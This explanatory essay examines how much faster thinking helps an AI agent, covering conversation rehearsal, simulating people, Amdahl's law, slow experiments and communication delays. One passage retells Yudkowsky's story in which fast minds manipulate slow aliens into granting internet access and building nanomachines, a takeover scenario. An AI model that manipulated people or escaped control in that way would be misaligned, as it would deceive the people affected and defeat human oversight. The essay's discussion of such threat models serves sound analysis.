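*Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (Yu, Chen and Yu, 2023) introduced GDP-Zero, a system that rehearses conversations in almost exactly this way. Its task was to persuade people to donate to the charity Save the Children. A single language model, the 2023 version of ChatGPT, suggested kinds of remark, wrote them out, played the other person, and estimated how willing that person now was to donate. To get the estimate, the system followed the imagined conversation with a direct request for a donation and sampled ten replies.

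Yu and colleagues had ChatGPT compare the planned replies with replies it wrote without planning. If planning made no difference, ChatGPT would choose the planned replies 50% of the time.

| Simulations per turn | Time per turn | Planned reply preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 seconds | 50.7% |
| 10 | 36 seconds | 50.9% |
| 20 | 75 seconds | 53.2% |
| 50 | 740 seconds | 59.3% |

The benefit appeared only after a lot of search. If the system ran 1,000 times faster than the original (k = 1,000), the 740 seconds would shrink to 0.74, which is nearly fast enough for a live conversation. Changing how readily the search tried new options also improved the result, with ten simulations reaching 57.8% in 36 seconds.

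People also talked to the system, which used ten simulations and took about 35 seconds per turn. They rated it 4.30 on a five-point scale for increasing their intention to donate, compared with 3.77 for ChatGPT without planning, and found it less manipulative. Only 35 to 40 people rated each version, and the increase in the probability of donating, from 0.73 to 0.79, was not statistically significant.

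Cicero, which Meta built in 2022, plans conversations without simulating them in words. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. As Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning*, Cicero predicts each player's moves from the board and the messages so far, chooses its own moves, and writes messages that fit its plan. Before sending a message, it recalculates what the players would do after reading it, and discards the message if sending it would leave Cicero worse off. Experts preferred the messages that passed this test to the rejected ones 62% of the time.

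In 40 online games against 82 people, Cicero's average score was 25.8%, more than twice its opponents' 12.4%. But its planning accounted only for how a message would affect moves in the current turn, not how it would affect a relationship over the rest of the game. It also had little control over when to ask a question.

Cicero's designers could not get these results just by having the program practise against itself. Enough self-play can in principle produce an unbeatable chess player, but in a game that requires cooperation, copies of a program may settle on habits that work among themselves and confuse people. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that this can happen even with infinite computing power. They dealt with it by using records of human games and penalising plans that strayed too far from how people play.

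Later work has tried to make rehearsal faster. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Broaden your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs using Semantic Space*, argue that searching for hundreds of seconds per turn is impractical in a live conversation. Their system, SCOPE, represents a conversation as a list of numbers that captures its meaning. Small models, trained on recorded conversations, predict how those numbers will change after each exchange and how good the result will be. The search needs the large language model only to suggest possible replies. SCOPE ran 70 times faster than search with a simulated speaker and found better replies within a practical time limit. For this one task, a better method gave the same speedup as a k of 70.

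A model can also rehearse during training. *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (Hwang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes ToMAgent, which practises on scenarios such as two campers with one blanket. The model writes two guesses about what each camper believes and wants, and two possible remarks for each guess. It then simulates up to four more turns and learns from the versions of the conversation in which both campers do well. This training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score for achieving goals from 5.25 to 6.84 out of 10, but a 7-billion-parameter model's score rose only from 7.26 to 7.67. In those tests, both speakers were copies of the same model. Harder scenarios with other partners compared the smaller model with an untrained version that also wrote down its guesses. The trained model's own score was higher with two partners and lower with two others.

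*Preference Tree Optimization* (Baruch, Butman and colleagues, 2026) used rehearsal to train a counselling model on virtual patients who smoked or were obese. Looking five steps ahead gave higher and steadier scores than judging each remark on its own. The search happens only during training, so the finished model can reply quickly. But GPT-3.5 both played the patients and judged the counsellor, so the model may partly have learned to say whatever GPT-3.5 rates highly.

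Researchers have also tried to make the simulated partner more realistic. In *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models* (2025), the simulated patients, students and sellers see only the conversation, so they can't respond to a strategy that a real person wouldn't know about. *UP-NRPA* (2026) plans with a profile of the specific user. Both changes address the main weakness of rehearsal, which is that the real person may not behave like the simulated one.

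### How well can a model imitate a particular person?

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours. The participants also answered surveys and played games for money. A language model then imitated each person and answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, without seeing that person's own answers. The results below come from an updated version of the study that used Claude Opus 5.5.

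| Basis for the prediction | Answers that matched the person's own |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Age, sex, race and other demographic facts | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Simulations were clearly more accurate when they had more information about people. As the last row shows, people contradicted about a fifth of their earlier answers, so a simulation can hardly be expected to predict their answers much more accurately than they repeat them. Most of the benefit came from a modest amount of information. When Park and colleagues removed 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

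*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reported much weaker results. Its digital twins were language models, each given one person's answers to over 500 questions. In 19 new studies, the researchers compared the twins with the real people on 164 measures, such as willingness to share a particular article, and scored how close their answers were. If a person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the twin scored 0.833. Random answers averaged 0.629, models given only demographic facts averaged 0.746, and the twins averaged 0.748, so the 500 answers barely raised the average score.

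They helped more with predicting how people differed, but the correlation between the twins and the people was still only about 0.20. On that evidence, a twin is a poor guide to which of two landlords is more likely to accept an offer.

The two studies asked different kinds of questions. Park and colleagues asked about politics, religion and family, and their interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues showed people new material, which is closer to rehearsal, where the agent wants to know how someone will react to a proposal they have never heard. The studies also used different models and measures, so the gap between their results doesn't have a single explanation.

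They agree that simulated people act more rationally than real ones, a weakness that matters for negotiation. In Park and colleagues' money games, the interviews and surveys didn't improve predictions of what people would do, and the simulations did no better than guessing that everyone would make the average choice. An agent that rehearses an offer with a partner who always takes the most profitable option may be unprepared for someone who turns down a good deal because it feels unfair.

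### Predicting the next reply

Conversation is harder to predict than survey answers because a person can say anything instead of choosing from a few options. *Before You Say It* (Samaradivakara, Liang et al., 2026) made the task easier by predicting what kind of thing a person would say next, such as deflecting a question or playing down a worry. Fourteen people wore smartwatches that recorded their speech for seven to ten days. A language model then extracted rules about each person from the transcripts, for example that the person deflects when an authority figure challenges them but not when a colleague does.

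Another model scored the predictions from 0 to 1. The average was 0.597 with the person's own rules, 0.463 with only the current conversation, and 0.460 with another participant's rules, so the improvement came from information about that particular person. Giving the model the raw transcripts raised the average only to 0.502. These scores measure similarity, so 0.597 doesn't mean about 60% of the predictions were right.

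Simulated people also tend to be too easy to deal with. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 language-model simulators. The best simulator scored 76.0 on an index of how closely its behaviour and feedback matched those of the human customers, while people compared with each other scored 92.7. The simulated customers gave all their details at once and rarely got frustrated. When the service agent made a mistake, they tended to quietly try something else, whereas the human customers pushed back. As a result, agents appeared more successful with simulated customers than they were with people. More capable models weren't reliably better simulators, except among OpenAI's models.

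*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) reports a similar problem in teaching. None of the practical methods it tested predicted students' errors well, and those errors are what a tutor most needs to prepare for.

Language models also misread each other. *Mind or Message?* (2026) analysed 160 simulated negotiations in which the researchers knew what each side wanted. The agents nearly always reached a deal but lost 20.5% of the value they could have shared. In 76.6% of the deals, they failed to take advantage of an issue on which both sides wanted the same thing. When the researchers changed only what an agent stood to gain, its estimate of its partner's preferences also changed. If such an agent rehearsed a conversation, its simulated partner would partly reflect its own interests.

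*Ψ-Bench* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It gave simulated debaters the profiles of real participants and had both groups talk to the same persuasive model, which scored about the same with each. This suggests that a simulation can be good enough to compare how well two ways of arguing work on average, even if it can't predict what one person will say. That comparison may be all a company needs to plan thousands of calls, but it may help less with a single call, such as the agent's call to the landlord.

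### How errors add up

Even good predictions become unreliable after a few exchanges. If the agent predicts each reply correctly 70% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of predicting four in a row and a 6% chance of predicting eight. Thinking faster doesn't change these odds unless it makes the individual predictions more accurate. Planning for several possible replies helps more. If the agent prepares for five replies at each exchange, and the real one is among them 90% of the time, it has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of being prepared for all of the first four.

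One wrongly predicted reply can also spoil the rest of the simulated conversation. If the simulated landlord loses their temper in the first exchange, every later line on that branch is about calming them down. Yu and colleagues reduced this problem by storing the sequence of planned moves and generating new replies when the search returned to it, so that one unlikely reply didn't decide the value of a whole branch.

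This works for random errors, but more simulations don't help an agent that always misjudges the landlord in the same way. The extra speed only makes it much more certain of the same wrong estimate. Suppose the landlord has a 40% chance of agreeing to an inspection, but the simulated landlord agrees 70% of the time. After 100 simulations, the agent's estimate will be 70%, give or take about 5 points. After a million, it will be 70%, give or take 0.05 points.

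Searching more options can make this false confidence worse, because the option with the highest score is often one that the simulator has overrated. If 1,000 openings are equally good and the simulator's scoring errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, the top-scoring opening will appear about 32 points better than it is. With three openings, it would appear about 8 points better.

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) show that letting a model think can make its predictions worse. They trained a small model to predict the next line in everyday conversations. In one version, another model rewarded it for replies with the same meaning and information as the real ones. The small model learned to write long, overly agreeable replies that scored well, but it became worse at predicting what people said. The table shows the average log-probability it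 gave to the real replies, where closer to zero is better.

| Training | Without thinking first | With thinking first |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | not reported |
| Rewards from a judge model | −4.4 | −10.2 |
| Directly on real replies | −1.72 | −1.24 |

Thinking helped only when the training rewarded accurate prediction of real people. The experiment compared thinking with no thinking, so it doesn't show what would happen if the same model thought a thousand times longer. The results also show that a reply can sound human without being the right prediction. When people judged whether the best model's reply or the real one was more natural, they chose the model's about half the time.

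### Asking instead of guessing

Asking the other person a question can correct an error that further simulation would repeat. Suppose the landlord is hesitating, and it is equally likely that they are short of money or doubt that the boiler is broken. Offering to spread the cost is worth 7 points if money is the problem and 3 if it isn't. Offering an inspection is worth 8 if they doubt the fault and 2 if they don't. Without asking, the agent averages 5 points with either offer. If it asks and gets an honest answer, it can choose the better offer and average 7.5.

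The question might take ten seconds of wall-clock time, which is nearly three hours of subjective time at k = 1,000. The agent could not learn which problem the landlord has by rehearsing, unless it had overlooked a clue, but it could work out which question would be most useful.

In *Is He Extroverted?*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study how to find the missing fact. They collected television drama characters' choices that are hard to predict without knowing a particular trait, such as whether the character cares about price. The model must name the trait, which an agent could then ask about. They found that models and people approached this task differently, so an agent might not ask the question a person would consider obvious.

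### What rehearsal offers when prediction is poor

Rehearsal can help even when the agent can't accurately predict the landlord's reply. The agent can look for an opening that works reasonably well with many kinds of landlord, including a busy one and one who is already angry. In the first boiler example, asking for an inspection scored at least 2 whatever the landlord said, while asking for a new boiler could score 0. The inspection is therefore the safer request even if the agent doesn't know how likely each reply is.

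For a rehearsal to work, the simulated people need to differ from one another in realistic ways. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap between their behavior and that of real users. Combining pairs of simulators that behaved differently narrowed the gap somewhat. Running one simulator many more times would help less, because it would leave out the same kinds of people each time.

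Rehearsal also lets the agent prepare answers. If the landlord might ask when the boiler was last serviced, the agent can find the date before the call. It doesn't need to know whether the question is likely, because an unused answer wastes only the time spent preparing it. With a high k, that time is short, so the agent could prepare for hundreds of questions that a slower one would have to leave out.

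Finally, an agent can rule out remarks that go badly with almost every simulated person. It can predict fairly safely that insulting a landlord will not help, even if it does not know how that particular landlord will respond to a polite request. Cicero's filter similarly rejected messages that would leave Cicero worse off, without having to find the best one. The experts preferred the messages it kept 62% of the time, which suggests that the filter was useful but often wrong. An agent with an overly cooperative simulator would also miss some bad remarks, because the simulated people would tolerate things that real people would not.

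## Which parts of a task do not speed up with thought?

However well an agent rehearses its call to the landlord, an engineer still has to drive to the flat and mend the boiler. Most jobs mix thinking with steps like these, which take the same wall-clock time at any k. Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole job. The computer designer Gene Amdahl set out the idea behind it in 1967, when he argued that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can use them. If thinking takes up a share p of the original time, then

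speedup of the whole task = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

| Share of the time spent thinking (p) | k = 10 | k = 1,000 | Unlimited k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

A two-year project that is half thinking would still take a year and nine hours at k = 1,000. Once k is large, reducing the waiting helps much more than raising k further. For a task that is 90% thinking, raising k from 1,000 to a million would increase the speedup from 9.9 to 10.0, while keeping k at 1,000 and removing nine tenths of the waiting would increase it to about 92.

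GPT-5.6 Sol writes up to 14 times faster on OpenAI's Ultrafast service, but it finished professional tasks only 5.6 times faster. According to Er, Cerebras ran the standard and Ultrafast versions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at the same medium reasoning setting. Putting k = 14 and a speedup of 5.6 into the formula gives a p of about 0.88. On that estimate, the standard version spent 12% of its time on things other than writing tokens, presumably including running programs and opening files. Even if the model wrote tokens instantly, it would finish only 8.7 times faster. The estimate is rough because 14 is a maximum. If the typical gain was 10, p would be 0.91 and the limit would be about 11 times faster.

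Amdahl's law assumes that speeding up one part of a task leaves the rest unchanged, which isn't always true. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Er used to wait a couple of minutes for a task to finish, and now gets the result before having time to switch to something else. Someone who stays on the task doesn't have to remember where they left off, so the human part of the work may get shorter too.

### Machines, cells and institutions

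A machine takes time to respond to a command. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Anders Sandberg, 2018) divides this delay into the time a signal takes to cross the machine and the time the machine's parts take to move. Both tend to grow in proportion to the machine's size.

Hanson therefore expects emulations that control equipment to think at a speed that suits the equipment. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he points out that people's reaction times are similar to the fraction of a second that small parts of the body take to swing back and forth. Reacting faster might sometimes help, but it would take too many resources. By the same reasoning, Hanson calculates that an emulation with a k of 1,000 would suit a body about a millimetre tall. If it used an ordinary robot arm that takes half a second to reach a cup, it would experience a wait of over eight minutes.

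A stronger motor would help a little, but the energy of a moving object rises with the square of its velocity. A two-kilogram robot hand moving at one metre a second has one joule of energy. To cover the same distance in a thousandth of the time, it would have to move at a kilometre a second, with a million joules, about the energy released by a quarter of a kilogram of TNT. The motor would have to supply that energy in a thousandth of the time, so it would need a billion times the power. Körding and Marinescu, in *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, give the example of a baseball batter. Even with an infinitely clever brain, the batter would still miss some balls because the balls are out of reach or too fast.

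Faster sensors also get less information from each reading. A camera that takes pictures a thousand times as often collects a thousandth of the light in each one. If that reduces the number of photons per picture from a million to a thousand, the chance variation in that number rises from about 0.1% to about 3%. Sandberg concludes that fast sensors need strong signals to work well.

Experiments on living things take even longer. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic head Dario Amodei, notes that growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and experiments on people years or even decades. Heating often speeds up a chemical reaction, but it kills cells if they get much hotter than normal. Many experiments also have to happen in sequence because each builds on the last.

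| Typical wait | Wall-clock time | Subjective time at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A robot arm reaches a cup | half a second | 8 minutes |
| Fast-growing bacteria double in number | 20 minutes | 2 weeks |
| A parcel arrives overnight | 12 hours | 1.4 years |
| An animal experiment ends | 3 months | 250 years |
| A clinical trial ends | 3 years | 3,000 years |

The agent can work on something else while it waits. With a hundred projects it might never be idle, though each project would still take at least as long as its slow steps.

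Some faults appear only with use. If a program crashes about once a month, its developers may wait a month to see the crash, however quickly they can fix it. Sandberg notes that more testers shorten the wait, so thirty might find the fault in a day. More testers would help less with a battery that fails after two years, because each battery would still take that long to fail.

Institutions are slow partly because people need time to deliberate, and partly by design. Sandberg describes societies as having layers that change at different speeds, from constitutions to fashions, and argues that the slow layers help people keep control of the fast ones. He thinks computers could speed up routine official decisions that follow clear rules, but people still need time to work out how to handle new situations. Amodei blames bureaucracy for some of the delay in clinical trials. New rules could remove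 that delay, but a trial that measures whether a drug keeps patients alive for five years would still have to follow them for five years.

### A year of work every day

In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, Gwern Branwen uses a room from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z* to ask how useful speed would be to someone cut off from the world. The room's door opens once a day, and the people inside live through a year while a day passes outside, so k is 365. Nobody can put one such room inside another to multiply the effect.

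Gwern finds surprisingly few uses for the time-dilation chamber. The occupants age normally, so someone who went in to earn a dozen doctorates would come out a few weeks later by outside time, having used up the best years of their life. They must bring a year's food, and they have no doctor unless one goes in with them. Nothing passes through the door until the year is over, so a researcher whose hard drive fails, or who forgot one document, may lose months. Isolated researchers also make mistakes that a colleague would have caught, and a group can talk itself into a bad idea with no outsider to object.

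A company might still pay for the chamber to win a race. Gwern imagines Google sending in the programmers of its Android phone software, who come out the next day with a year's worth of improvements. Other engineers then have to review the changes, test them in the real world and get them to customers, all at the usual speed. A hedge fund might gain more, because its analysts could take everything they need with them. Most computing would gain little, since 365 cheap servers outside can do in a day what one server in the chamber does in a year, except when a calculation's steps have to happen in order. Gwern concludes that a world with such chambers would look much like ours.

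An emulated brain running at 365 times human speed is in a similar position, but Gwern lists four differences. First, it can communicate. A web page that loads in one second takes six minutes of subjective time, which is painful but much better than waiting up to a year for the door to open, and it can do something else in the meantime or slow down to ordinary speed. Second, it relies on the outside world's power stations and chip factories instead of bringing its own supplies, so many more minds can run fast. Third, its abilities aren't fixed. It can get new data and equipment when it needs them, and it has options that people lack, such as copying itself. Fourth, it doesn't age, so it could earn the dozen doctorates and still have its career ahead of it.

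Gwern suspects that people who dismiss the value of speed are picturing a mind shut in the chamber. The four differences answer many of their objections, but how much communication helps depends on how quickly the outside world responds. If a colleague takes an hour to answer a question, the networked mind waits 15 days of subjective time, while someone in the chamber waits six months on average just for the door to open. If an experiment outside takes a month, both wait 30 subjective years.

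The chamber also has an advantage over an emulation because it speeds up everything inside it, not only thought. Gwern suggests using it to mature wine and cheese, or to study ageing in monkeys, which would live out their lives in about a month of outside time. An emulation studying monkeys would have to wait for them to age at the normal rate.

### Can thought replace experiments?

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism* (2008), he argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about existing research, because most of the necessary data don't exist yet. Likewise, he argues, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Researchers can speed up a simulation of a cell, but they still have to test it against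 real cells, which live at their own pace. Kelly accepts that AI would make science faster, but not that it would bring instant cures. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* also suggests that some technologies may not advance much faster until someone has built the physical infrastructure for the experiments.

Tom Reed applies a similar argument to skills in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). He thinks an AI that improved itself inside a data centre would not become good at running a company or negotiating, because those skills take practice, and the data to practise on come only from dealing with real customers and opponents. He compares this to his experience of Twilight Imperium, a board game that lasts about twelve hours. He plans his strategy for weeks beforehand, and the plan is useless about five minutes into the game. Playing more games would probably have helped him more than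 extra planning time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, takes a very different view in the short story *That Alien Message*. In a world where the average person is much cleverer than in ours, stars begin to change brightness, one every second. After about a month and a half, the changes add up to 4.2 million bits, which form a single frame of a film from another universe. The next frame arrives ten years later. By the third, scientists have worked out much of the other universe's physics. The aliens who made the film are slow and not very bright. People learn about their psychology, persuade them to provide internet access, and trick one of them into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. The time from the first conversation to the machines is half a billion years for humanity and three days for the aliens, a k of about 60 billion.

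Yudkowsky wrote the story to argue that people use only a tiny part of the information in what they see. In theory, each bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, so a frame of 4.2 million bits could narrow them enormously, even though much of it is repetition. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

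The story supports Kelly more than it first appears to. After ten years of work on the first frame, the scientists still have two leading theories, until the first 128 bits of the second frame show which is right. Later they learn from the aliens' experiments and use the aliens' laboratories. Yudkowsky also claims only that the superintelligence would consider relativity, perhaps while thinking Newton's theory more likely. To choose between the two theories, it would need to observe a difference in what they predict. For an apple falling on Earth, that difference is roughly one part in a billion, far too small for a webcam to detect. A fast mind might learn much more from existing data about cells than people have, but only if those data contain some evidence of the answer.

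Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that even very intelligent minds must sometimes wait for experimental results, but argue that such minds would find ways to wait less. They make this case in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A fast thinker may realise that existing data already answer its question, or replace one slow test with many quick, rough ones. It can run several tests at once and separate the results afterwards. It can build something that works whichever of its guesses is right, as engineers did when they gave GPS satellites one clock that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't.

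Amdahl's formula leaves out this effect if we hold the slow part fixed. Suppose a project takes ten months of thinking and ten month-long experiments, run one after another. At k = 1,000, the project takes just over ten months, about half the original time. If better planning also reduces the number of experiments to three, it takes just over three months, a speedup of about 6.6.

A laboratory can also start possible follow-up experiments before it knows which one it will need. If each experiment takes a month and has three possible outcomes, running three stages at once requires 13 experiments instead of three, but finishes in one month instead of three. This works only when the follow-ups don't need anything that the earlier experiments produce, such as a new strain of mice.

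Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project as evidence that people can shorten the slow parts of research. It finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget. Its researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. But the project still took 13 years, and the researchers needed the earlier years to get those methods.

Amodei's example of CRISPR is more persuasive. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes, so the delay seems to have been due to the lack of an idea. He thinks that having many more talented researchers could increase the rate of such discoveries by ten times or more. Treatments based on these discoveries would still need trials.

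### How far ahead can a fast mind predict?

An agent could skip an experiment if it could predict the result, but some systems magnify small errors too quickly. Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), gives the example of weather. Forecasters have measurements from a limited number of places, and small mistakes in their picture of today's weather grow until the forecast is useless. If errors double at a steady rate,

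useful forecast length = doubling time × log₂(largest acceptable error / starting error)

Suppose errors in forecasting a chaotic system double every two days, and a forecast is useful until the starting error has grown about a thousandfold. That takes ten doublings, or 20 days. Measurements a thousand times as precise would add another 20 days. A computer a thousand times as fast would add nothing if the old one could already finish the calculation in time. Amodei expects even very powerful AI to predict chaotic systems only slightly further ahead than people and computers can now.

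Sotala suggests that similar limits may apply to predicting how societies behave, but he doubts that people are close to them. In a forecasting contest organised by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the best participants beat professional intelligence analysts who could read classified material. They also predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. Most of the questions were outside their expertise, so they seem to have done better by reasoning well about the available information, which a fast mind would have plenty of time to do.

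However, the agent's predictions might not improve very fast. The research on expertise that Sotala reviews found that people learn to predict well when they get quick, clear feedback, as weather forecasters do and intelligence analysts often don't. At k = 1,000, an agent sees one new day of weather for every 2.7 years of thought. It can practise on old records, but these contain only what somebody measured at the time.

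### AI research

The dispute over experiments is especially important for AI research. Most of this research happens on computers, so fast AI systems could do a lot of it. But researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works, which takes time and many chips.

Greenblatt and Lifland compare three imaginary companies in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. All three have the same total computing power, measured in years of work by an H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia.

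| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | all average for a leading AI company | the usual mix | all among the best in the world |
| Total computing power | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

AutomatedCorp represents one wall-clock year at a company with 200,000 AI researchers, each working 50 times faster than a person. That 50 includes a factor of three for working around the clock, so their k is at most about 17.

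Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match everything SlowCorp achieves in a tenth of its year or less. They argue that if cutting researchers' time, numbers and talent slows progress that much, increasing all three should speed it up by a similar factor. They therefore expect AutomatedCorp to progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is 20 times.

Greenblatt and Lifland also consider why the comparison might not work in both directions. Extra staff help less as a company grows, so they made the increase in staff ten times as large as the decrease. SlowCorp might do especially badly because people need time to get started, and a week is very short. AI research could also resemble farming, where a hundredth of the usual water ruins the wheat but a hundred times as much hardly helps. They doubt this, because the computing power used in AI research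 has grown roughly ten-million-fold since 2012, so there is nothing special about the present balance between researchers and chips. They add that beings who thought 50 times more slowly than people could have the same debate about a company like NormalCorp, and would be wrong to assume that more speed would soon stop helping.

The computing power available to each researcher shows why many people remain unconvinced. For every year that one researcher works, SlowCorp has 625,000 chip-years, NormalCorp 2,500, and AutomatedCorp one. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that better algorithms will by then have reduced the computation needed to train a model like GPT-4 to about 15,000 chip-hours. Even so, each researcher at AutomatedCorp could do only one such training run every 1.7 years of subjective time, with no computing power left for other experiments.

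Smaller experiments cost less, but ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones, so researchers test the promising ones at close to full scale. If the number of these large tests limits progress, faster thinking helps mainly by choosing them better. Critics also object that SlowCorp would fail partly because it had to use methods developed for a company with far more time and staff. A company that had always had so little of both would have adapted, so the drop from NormalCorp to SlowCorp may exaggerate how much a company would gain from having more time and staff than NormalCorp.

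The thought experiment can't show how much of the gain would come from speed, because it changes the researchers' speed, number and ability together. OpenAI's experience with Ultrafast may eventually provide some evidence. OpenAI hopes to run several rounds of experiments a day, which is plausible if its researchers spend much of their time preparing experiments and reading the results, but faster thinking doesn't shorten an eight-hour training run.

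### Mathematics

A mathematical proof needs no laboratory work or deliveries, and a computer can check it if someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean. If thinking speed matters most where nothing else causes delay, its effects should be clearest in mathematics. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who warns that people are using up the good open problems and that these may become scarce. Tao writes that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first.

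Speed is only one possible reason for this. The models have also become better at mathematics, and companies can run many attempts at once. Understanding AI, a newsletter, guesses that OpenAI's Astra solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures the company tried. If that is right, the number of problems attempted probably mattered a great deal. Measuring the effect of speed alone would require testing one model on the same open problems at several speeds, with the same deadline.

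Mathematics also has a slow part if the aim is for people to understand the results. Mathematicians read and discuss proofs at human speed, so a fast AI system could solve problems much faster than they could learn from the solutions.

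## How do communication and teamwork limit a fast thinker?

An agent that works alone sets its own pace, but one that needs an answer from someone else has to wait while the messages travel and the other party thinks. When both parties think very fast, the travel time can be most of the delay.

No message travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second. If two minds are a distance d apart, a question and its answer cover 2d between them, which takes at least 2d/c of wall-clock time, where c is the speed of light. The subjective delay is k times as long. If the minds will tolerate a subjective delay of t, then k × 2d/c can't exceed t, so

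greatest distance = c × t / (2k)

Hanson calculates that ems with a k of 1,000 must be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. The formula gives that distance for a delay of 0.1 seconds, roughly a fast human reaction time. In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, the engineer Keith Henson allows a delay of two seconds, as on a poor telephone line, and gets 300 metres for a k of a million.

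| k | Greatest distance for a 0.1-second delay | Greatest distance for a 2-second delay | Subjective round trip to the far side of the Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 km | 300,000 km | 0.13 seconds |
| 10 | 1,500 km | 30,000 km | 1.3 seconds |
| 1,000 | 15 km | 300 km | 2.2 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 15 m | 300 m | 1.5 days |

Real networks are slower than this because light travels through optical fibre at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, and the equipment along the way adds delays.

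Henson also calculates how many minds could live within 300 metres of each other. He imagines a hollow sphere in the deep ocean, where cold water can carry away the heat. A single layer of coffee-cup-sized computers over its surface would hold about 28 million minds. Ten times the speed means a tenth of the diameter and a hundredth of the surface, so at a k of 10 million the sphere would hold only 280,000. Some of his longer-range figures are too high. For a k of a million, he puts the subjective round trip to the far side of the Earth's orbit at 2,169 years, but light makes that trip in about 33 minutes, which is 63 subjective years and still far too long for a conversation.

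Distance also limits the size of a single mind. A human brain is about 15 centimetres long, and its fastest nerve signals, at about 100 metres a second, cross it in 1.5 milliseconds. A mind a million times faster would have to send signals across in 1.5 nanoseconds, and light travels only 45 centimetres in that time. A larger mind could still run at that speed, but its distant parts would have to work more independently than the parts of a brain do.

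### Local copies and separate cultures

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computer hardware, has argued that the "subjective speed of light" would shape whole societies of fast minds. At a k of a million, light covers 300 metres per subjective second, about the speed of a jet airliner. A connection that carries a gigabyte per second delivers only a kilobyte per subjective second, so a gigabyte takes over 11 subjective days to arrive. Cannell therefore expects fast minds to keep a copy of most of the internet nearby instead of browsing it.

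Cannell also expects them to drift apart. When messages took months to cross a continent, new words and customs arose in each place faster than they could spread, and languages split into dialects and then into new languages. The telegraph and the telephone helped reverse this. He estimates that a k of a million would return the world to conditions before the telegraph, and a k of a billion to those of prehistory. He thinks a world government, or even a single world market, would be unlikely to hold together at such speeds.

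At a k of a million, though, a reply from the far side of the Earth would take a day and a half of subjective time, and European scientists kept in touch for centuries by letters that took much longer. Delay alone would probably not separate fast minds until k was far higher. At a billion, the same reply would take four years. Limited bandwidth could separate them sooner, because each community would produce a million times as much new writing per day and could send only a small part of it elsewhere. One reader of Cannell's essay pointed out that latency and bandwidth are different problems. Engineers can add bandwidth by laying more cables, but the speed of light sets a minimum delay.

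Other readers objected that Cannell's minds were oddly impatient. A fast mind could wait, slow down or work on something else, just as it could during a slow experiment. One reader wrote that if he got bored watching a bullet cross a room, he would go to sleep for a few milliseconds.

These replies deal with boredom, but the mind still has to wait for the answer or decide without it. Trading firms pay to put their computers next to a stock exchange because prices can change before a message from further away arrives. Robots and vehicles that share what they see have the same problem, since their surroundings can change before a message arrives. *AgentComm-Bench* (2026) found that with a message delay of half a second, agents acted on observations that were 10 to 15 decisions old. If they decided ten times as often and the delay stayed the same, the observations would be 100 to 150 decisions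 old.

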